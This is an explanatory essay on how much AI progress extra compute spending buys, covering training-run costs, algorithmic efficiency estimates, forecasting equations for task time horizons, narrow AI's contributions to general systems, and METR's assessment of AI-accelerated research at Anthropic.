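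The proofs suggest that AI can produce original ideas when checking them takes little time or compute. This is the case in some AI research, where an agent can change a training method, train a small model overnight and measure whether the error fell. But a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one, and an idea about continual learning might take months of use to judge. In those cases, an AI doing this research would need enough compute to tell the next transformer from the other 49 ideas, as Patel said human researchers do.

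## How much progress extra spending buys

Better methods have recently contributed more to AI progress than larger training runs, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Labs usually keep such data secret, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had long assumed much more. The 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

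Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Both can be true because a lab spends far more on finding a good method than on the final run that uses it.

### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays for an hour on a chip, so the cost of a run depends on assumptions. The earlier estimate of $225 million assumed Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, running at a quarter of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If they run at 40% of peak speed instead, the run costs less:

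10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

70 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

Other reasonable assumptions give sums on both sides of these two.

| Share of peak speed | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 40% | $105 million | $140 million | $211 million |
| 50% | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |

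Training with shorter, less precise numbers could lower some costs further, because chips process them faster. A lab that doubled its training speed this way would pay about $70 million instead of $140 million. But $100 million to $200 million is a fair range for most purposes, and a company far smaller than Anthropic could afford it.

### Where the other billions go

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, enough for about 64 training runs at $140 million each. That was nearly four times the $2.3 billion EconoTimes reported for the same months of 2025, although most of the new models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

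This rough breakdown of 2026 spending uses Downing's estimate for serving customers and assumes that a tenth of the rest goes to final training runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

| Use of compute, January–June 2026 | Approximate cost | Equivalent number of 10²⁶ FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | up to $2.9 billion | 21 |
| Final training runs | $0.6 billion | 4 |
| Experiments and other research | $5.4 billion | 39 |

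The last row includes work on unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had three of these between August and November 2026, and the newest scored well above any Claude model available to customers. Some of the research compute also runs AI agents that do research. In one week of July, these agents used about 12% of the research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

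Larger models explain another part of the gap, since Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the year's releases. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, which would cost about $420 million at the rates above. For the model that Anthropic planned to start training in January 2027, he guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about $2.1 billion. Nesov is an outsider, and his earlier guesses for Claude were too high. If these are roughly right, the price of a frontier training run will soon be several times higher, even as better methods make smaller runs more useful.

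Kaplan was also making a policy argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs agree to slow down at certain levels of pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would miss much of the progress, and Anthropic also wants laws that apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP to start at 10²⁵. His case is therefore stronger if capable models need little compute, but he supported the argument with unusually detailed numbers, some of them from OpenAI.

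### How fast methods improve

Reinforcement learning is the clearest recent case of a method raising capability without a better pre-trained model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. OpenAI therefore gained more capability by training o3 to reason than by improving pre-training for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but a lab that had put all its money into pre-training would have missed this gain.

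To measure progress across many models, researchers first need a common scale, because each test soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

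Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and the slope describes how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues used a single scale of model ability to compare how much compute newer and older models need to reach the same level. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier study led by Ho had found an improvement of about threefold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

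Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level of ability, the author fitted a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

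| Estimate | Improvement per year | Cost, a year later, of matching a $140 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study led by Ho | 3× | $47 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | $23 million |
| MIRI, median | 16× | $9 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | $2 million |

In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the high figures. Their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look much more efficient. That makes the high figures a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve, though they may still be a fair guide to how much a follower can save by letting someone else go first.

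Even the sixfold estimate supports Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated. If the compute in a training run triples in a year while methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold, and on a logarithmic scale the better methods account for 62% of the growth. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by a LessWrong author, contains a similar guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. But these percentages don't measure how much it cost to find the better methods.

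### Ideas that work only at scale

Some ideas appear nearly worthless until a lab tries them on a large model. Earlier work had estimated that AI methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models and measured the effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They could explain only a small part of the estimated gain, and adding improvements from other published work still left the total below 100-fold.

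Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. According to the summary of the work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model. A second large gain came in 2022, when researchers learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of its training data. This corrected an earlier recipe named after Kaplan.

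Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). In it, a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word, saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. At the rates above, the small run costs about $140 and the large one $14 million. A university could do the small run hundreds of times and conclude that the idea hardly mattered, while a lab that could afford the large run would see the fourfold gain.

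Ideas partly depend on money, as Sutskever argued in 2017. This complicates comparing the two, because a method discovered when training runs were small can look far better after budgets have grown. If spending had stayed flat, researchers would have had the same idea but gained much less from it.

Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small when a company measures its progress often. His question is whether AI systems could cause an intelligence explosion, in which they improve AI software faster and faster, without more hardware. Past rates of algorithmic progress would be misleading evidence if they depended on growing budgets. He compares two ways to measure a year's gain, again with invented numbers:

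- A lab trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the gain is 3.3-fold.
- The lab uses its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of its 2025 run. Its 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

The second figure excludes the help that the new methods got from a larger budget. Without that help, the lab would still have made about three-quarters as much algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Davidson guesses that companies repeat such measurements every few months. Their runs would have grown even less in that time, so the difference would be smaller.

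His reply is convincing over short periods, if companies do measure progress this way. But over a decade the small differences add up, and the compute used in the largest runs can grow a thousandfold or more. He also doesn't deny that a lab needs large runs to tell which ideas will work on large models.

Some improvements don't come from an identifiable idea. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, another LessWrong contribution, compares three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it used the older, less efficient balance of model size and data. Likely reasons include cleaner data and careful engineering, which a lab can pay for but which don't appear as discoveries in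 published papers.

### Two equations that link spending to progress

A lab that gets more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, devised the measure and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

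Their first equation relates the time horizon, Y, to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how experiments improve the algorithms:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

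Divide the second equation by A to get the percentage growth of the algorithms:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If experiment compute rises, the algorithms improve faster. As they improve, A gets larger and pulls their growth back down. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of ninefold a year is threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of this adjustment to take only months, as long as compute keeps growing as fast as it has.

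The time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, and under these equations that can happen only if F is a power law. A given percentage increase in effective compute then always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon, and the constant γ says how large it is:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, which gives their main result:

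growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

The time horizon's growth rate is proportional to g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate. Suppose a lab triples its research compute every year and its algorithms also become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and if γ is one half, the horizon grows threefold, the square root of nine. If the lab's compute instead grows 1.73-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, its algorithms also improve only 1.73-fold. Effective compute then grows threefold and the horizon 1.73-fold.

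So algorithms can account for most of the progress while money still controls its pace. In the example, better algorithms contribute half of the growth, but the lab would lose that half too if it stopped buying compute for experiments.

The result also gives a rough price for progress. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so each doubling of research compute came with about one doubling of the horizon, or about seven months of progress at the old pace. Doubling research compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost Anthropic another $6 billion or so over those six months, and more if its orders had raised the price of chips. Part of the benefit would have come later, after the extra experiments had produced better methods.

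### Llama, Qwen and the forecast for 2033

Whitfill and colleagues' equations predict that if the algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They tested this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ greatly in compute but hardly at all in method. Llama's horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual, and the researchers estimated the rest from scores on other tests.

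Once each combination of model family and test had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text regardless of size, so the balance between data and model size differed between models. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

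That is good evidence for a steady return on training compute over a range of about 10,000-fold. But it comes from only two model families, and it doesn't test the second equation, because a straight line for models that share an algorithm can't show whether better algorithms come from experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if compute kept growing at its old pace. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown begins.

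The forecast assumes that labour does not limit progress. The second equation contains no researchers, human or artificial, so adding more of them does not change its result. Whitfill and colleagues present this assumption as plausible and convenient, and note that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

They also sketch a version that includes researchers' labour. Suppose algorithms depend equally on experiment compute and labour, the two have been growing equally fast, and better algorithms account for half of all progress. If compute growth then halves while the workforce keeps growing at the same rate, the time horizon grows 62.5% as fast as before, compared with 50% in the version without labour. The slowdown would still be serious, but a lab could offset some of it by hiring.

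### What has changed since the forecast

The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, close to its old growth rate, although rising chip prices accounted for some of the increase. Anthropic's spending on compute grew even faster.

Progress also seems to have sped up, contrary to the assumption of a steady rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The index is a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. This suggests that a new method can raise the return on compute, in which case a forecast that uses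 a constant from earlier years will underestimate progress.

AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Extending that time horizon from an eight-hour day to a month of about 167 working hours takes 4.4 doublings. The table starts from a one-day horizon in December 2026 and applies the rule that halving the growth of compute doubles the time needed. The five-month pace comes from the trend in Ho and colleagues.

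| Doubling time at the present growth of compute | One-month tasks, if that growth continues | One-month tasks, if that growth halves now |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
| 5 months | autumn 2028 | summer 2030 |

With the newer starting point and faster pace, AI can do one-month tasks about three years before 2033 even if spending slows immediately, though the slowdown still causes a delay of nearly two years. Measurements may not show which row of the table is right, because the old METR test has become too easy for the best models. Real work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI that finishes month-long test tasks could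 therefore be much further from AGI than the dates in the table imply.

A strict link between compute and progress also fits poorly with what happened at OpenAI in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their pre-training loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the preceding years. OpenAI's compute did not start growing seven times as fast. Kaplan's numbers are a reason to be careful with this measure, because they show that loss and capability often don't change together.

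gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that would preserve the link over longer periods. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When its engineers solved the problem, they applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with compute they hadn't been able to use well. If this is right, money was not the limit on OpenAI's pre-training during those two years, because the lab had to solve a technical problem before more compute could help. The earlier spending then paid off late, in a sudden burst that a model of smooth growth can't predict.

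Kaplan's disclosure raises a different problem, because it suggests that training and experiments no longer take fixed shares of the budget. In the extreme case, a lab would stop increasing the size of its training runs but keep tripling its experiments. In the example with γ of one half, its effective compute would then grow threefold a year, entirely from better algorithms, and the horizon would grow 1.73-fold. Anthropic has not slowed down like this, so either its largest runs are still growing or its experiments, and the people and agents who design them, have become more productive than the equations allow.

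### Can researchers replace chips?

A chip shortage matters less if a lab can make up for it by hiring more researchers, because money can then buy progress even when no chips are for sale. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its chips per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. At an elasticity of zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of chips, as in the imaginary lab with 200 chips per researcher. Above one, chips and researchers replace each other fairly easily.

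Suppose chips and researchers start out equally important, and a lab increases its research staff tenfold without adding chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.5, the lab would do about 4.6 times as much research, but if it is zero, the lab would do no more than before.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using figures on compute, staff and pay at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, compute got cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought much more of it per researcher. Their first analysis gives an elasticity well above one, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

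The second analysis assumes that experiments are useful only if they grow in proportion to the largest models. If a lab's compute and the compute needed for a frontier model both grow tenfold, the lab can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments per researcher hardly rose as compute got cheaper, and the elasticity is close to zero. The same history therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative.

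The second analysis is more plausible for ideas whose benefits depend on scale, because nobody can recognise them in a small run. But the first is right for improvements that show up at any scale, and Gundlach's team found that the benefits of many innovations didn't depend much on scale. The right answer is probably somewhere between the two, and it may differ from one kind of research to another. Whitfill and Wu could not tell which analysis was better because they had only four labs, rough estimates of their compute and about ten years of data.

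Newer evidence suggests that labour matters more than the compute-only model allows. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. METR's range for the increase was wide, from 1.3-fold to threefold. If extra research labour sped up progress that much, a shortage of it must have been holding Anthropic back. But AI labour also runs on chips, so a lab can't use it to get around a chip shortage the way it could by hiring people.

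### What a cut in research compute would cost

Another way to gauge the value of research compute is to estimate how much cutting it would slow progress. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies slow down by moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In what they call a rough estimate, capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

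A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. In their illustration of how a lab might use its compute today, capabilities research takes 64%. Reducing that share to 15% leaves capabilities researchers with slightly less than a quarter of the compute they had. But if the lab's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about the rate at which OpenAI's research compute grew until 2025, they will have as much as before after 1.2 years.

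This seems a small setback for losing more than three-quarters of the research compute, but compute has been growing so fast that even a large cut sets a lab back by only a year or so. Slower growth does more damage in the long run because each year the lab falls further behind where it would have been. A company that misses one funding round but then recovers would therefore lose much less than one whose budget stops growing for good.

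The calculation works for the whole field only if every leading lab accepts the cap. If one lab cut its compute alone, other labs could hire its researchers or rent the chips it gave up, and the field might lose only a few months. The calculation also leaves out changes in how productive each chip is. If AI agents were making research faster every month, a year of reduced experimentation could delay progress by more than the time compute takes to return to its old level.

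### Evidence that would settle it

Labs already have much of the evidence outsiders need to judge how much progress extra spending buys. Davidson wants labs to train models with their newest methods but only the previous year's compute, and to publish the results. Repeating this over several years would show how much progress would continue on a flat budget. A test using 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million at the rates above, less than Anthropic spent on computing on a typical day in 2026.

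Regular accounts of how labs use their compute would show whether experiments produce the better algorithms. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed tracking compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but its figures cover only one week in July, which is too short to reveal a trend. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips and let an independent auditor check the totals. With several years of such records, researchers could see whether a lab's algorithms improve faster after it gives experiments a larger share of its compute.

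Secrecy is the main obstacle to answering this question. Evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the disagreement.

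An experiment would be easier to interpret. A large lab could randomly assign its research teams to three groups, then double the chips of one group, double the staff of another, and leave the third unchanged. After six months, it could use each group's best methods to train models of the same size and compare them. If the teams with more chips improved most, compute had been limiting their progress, and more money would help as long as the lab could buy more chips. If doubling either input alone achieved little, the lab would need to test doubling both before concluding that its researchers had run out of good ideas.

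## How progress in narrow AI feeds general systems

Demand for video games, web search and short videos funded much of the hardware that later trained general AI. Narrow AI can also help general AI by earning money, producing methods that work elsewhere and speeding up research. But narrow products also use chips and engineers that a lab could have put into research, so some people who want AGI think these products slow progress toward it.

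### Chips bought for other purposes

Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia had designed for video games and sold for about $500 each. Training took five to six days. The two cards could perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is at least 60 million times as large.

A university could afford $1,000 of hardware, but not the cost of designing the chips. Nvidia spent about $1 billion on research and development in its 2012 financial year, and most of that money came from customers who wanted better graphics. Nobody would have spent that much on a chip for neural networks, which few people then expected to work so well.

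Google designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), because of a narrow application, voice search. According to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. Its engineers then designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. On Google's own programs, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and graphics chips of the time.

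Google's line of TPU chips began with voice search. The first TPU could only run trained models, and Google still bought graphics chips to train them. In July 2016, 61% of its TPUs ran a simple kind of network that included part of search ranking, 29% ran the kind it used for translation, and 5% ran image-style networks, including AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Later TPUs could also train models, and Google used them for its general-purpose Gemini models. In October 2025 Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, agreed to use up to a million TPUs.

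Meta used graphics chips for Llama, its family of language models, that it had ordered after a shortage at Reels, its short-video service. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the purchase in April 2024 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* episode. Reels had started to recommend videos from strangers as well as from accounts that people followed, which raised the number of videos it might show someone from thousands to hundreds of millions. Meta didn't have enough chips to catch up with TikTok as quickly as Zuckerberg wanted. He ordered enough for Reels and the other feeds, then doubled the order in case Meta found another use for them, which he guessed at the time would also involve content.

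But Meta used most of its chips for its narrow products. Zuckerberg expected the company to have 350,000 chips by the end of 2024, while its two clusters for training large models had 22,000 to 24,000 each, together at most 14% of the total. Meta used much of the rest to train recommendation models and serve users.

Gaming sales helped fund the chips used for general AI when the AI market was too small to fund them itself. AI hardware no longer depends on that money, since data-centre chips now bring in around nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue.

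### Money from adverts and from code

Meta made an operating profit of about $69 billion in 2024, and nearly all of its revenue came from adverts. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Meta made that much profit in about eight hours. Even if the final run used only a tenth of the research compute behind the model, the total would be about three days' profit.

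Advertising money did not keep Meta at the frontier. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, called Meta's next very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, an "epic fail". It described Meta's and Google's earlier strategy as "AI Incrementalism", using AI mainly to improve existing products and target adverts. Meta then spent heavily on clusters and researchers to catch up. Meta could have paid for a training run of Behemoth's size many times over, so its trouble with the model is good evidence that it did not lack cash.

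Product needs can also push a company towards general AI. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta gave coding little priority in Llama 2 because few people would ask a WhatsApp assistant about code. Meta then found that training on code made a model reason more rigorously in other subjects. A customer-service assistant also needed several steps of reasoning, because customers often don't know exactly what they want. Zuckerberg concluded that Meta would have to solve general intelligence to build its ordinary products, and increased its investment.

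By contrast, Anthropic gets a large part of its money from coding tools. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its tools can do an hour-long programming task for $0.30, while a person would charge about $30. Anthropic spends the revenue on compute to build better models, which bring in more revenue. But the product is a general model sold for a particular job, so this is closer to general AI funding itself than to narrow AI funding it.

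The difference affects how dependable the money is. If Meta loses its lead in language models, it still has advertising profits to spend on the next model, whereas programmers can leave Anthropic within weeks if a rival's model is better. But Meta's executives have to keep choosing to spend advertising money on general AI, and shareholders may object. Anthropic has less choice, because its product would stop selling if it stopped the research.

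### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. One of its neural networks first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions in their games. That network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its choices to win more often. A second network, the value network, learned to estimate from a position which side would win. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a tree search, which explores the most promising sequences of moves before choosing one.

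Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, use some techniques from narrow AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it trained one, R1. An early version, R1-Zero, started from the general model V3 and attempted mathematics and programming problems, while a computer checked the answers and rewarded the correct ones. Its score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

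| Part of AlphaGo | Counterpart in R1-Zero | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human moves | Pre-training on human text | The two are similar, but language modelling developed separately |
| Reinforcement learning from wins and losses | Reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Playing against itself | None; people supply the problems | No |
| Value network | None; the method compares several answers to the same problem | No |
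| Tree search | A long chain of reasoning | Only the general idea of computing more before deciding |

DeepSeek tried tree search and abandoned it. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at every step, so the search has too many branches. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also couldn't train a value network to reliably judge unfinished reasoning.

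Researchers also brought the idea of computing more before deciding from narrow AI to general systems. Noam Brown built poker programs before joining OpenAI, where he worked on its first reasoning model, o1. By his account, letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds before deciding improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger would have. Poker has very little to do with general intelligence, but it let him learn this at low cost.

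OpenAI released o1 more than eight years after AlphaGo's match. One reason for the wait is that a model can learn from its successes only if it has some. The model that became R1-Zero already solved about 15% of the competition problems before this training began. If a weaker model solved one in a million, its developer would pay for a million attempts to get one useful reward. Pre-training had to make models good enough first, and that took a great deal of compute, so the field could use the idea from AlphaGo, a narrow system, only once it had more money.

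Like AlphaGo, the method works best on tasks where results are easy to check. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress since 2024 may therefore not extend to other tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and the last few per cent

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. Gemini models generate changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. The system works only on problems that have such a test, so it is a narrow tool built from a general model.

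AlphaEvolve made an important matrix calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only around 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that in total. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

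A 1% saving on a $140 million training run is worth $1.4 million. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute would save about $70 million from a 0.7% reduction, half the cost of that run. These are good returns for a research project, but they don't change how long a lab can go without new investment. The engineering time saved may matter more, because DeepMind said that this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

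### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. They saw unreleased models' scores but did not test those models themselves.

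The team's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Including unreleased models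 raises the estimate, which was about 1.7 before METR added the latest of them, according to Mowshowitz.

METR guessed that about 80% of this came from AI, with substantial uncertainty. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic's total compute bill had nearly quadrupled in a year, and a larger budget for experiments may also have contributed.

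In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight. Todd points out that an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

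The result surprised outsiders who had tried to estimate the effect. In April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of a researcher's work, experiments also need chips, and better algorithms are only part of progress. For total progress to double, AI must have multiplied the work researchers get done by much more than two.

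### Cotra's tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to calculate how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. If algorithms normally account for 62% of progress, as in the earlier example, and training compute grows at its old pace, then doubling the total requires:

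growth of algorithms = (2 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 2.6 times the old rate

Her own range is about 2 to 3. She assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute contribute equally to better algorithms. If only labour increases, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase 4- to 9-fold to make improvement 2 to 3 times faster. Good ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster. She thinks the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold after several months of faster research.

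Cotra compares this to giving researchers ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it through any amount of hiring. She also thinks Anthropic's capabilities progress has already crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy, set at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In its prospectus, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

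Each step of the calculation is reasonable, but the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour can partly replace experiment compute. The history of four labs was consistent with anything from easy replacement to almost none. If replacement is very hard, even a hundredfold increase in labour could not have doubled the pace, and something else must explain part of METR's result. The poll's 12-fold result agrees with Cotra's figure but is weak support for it.

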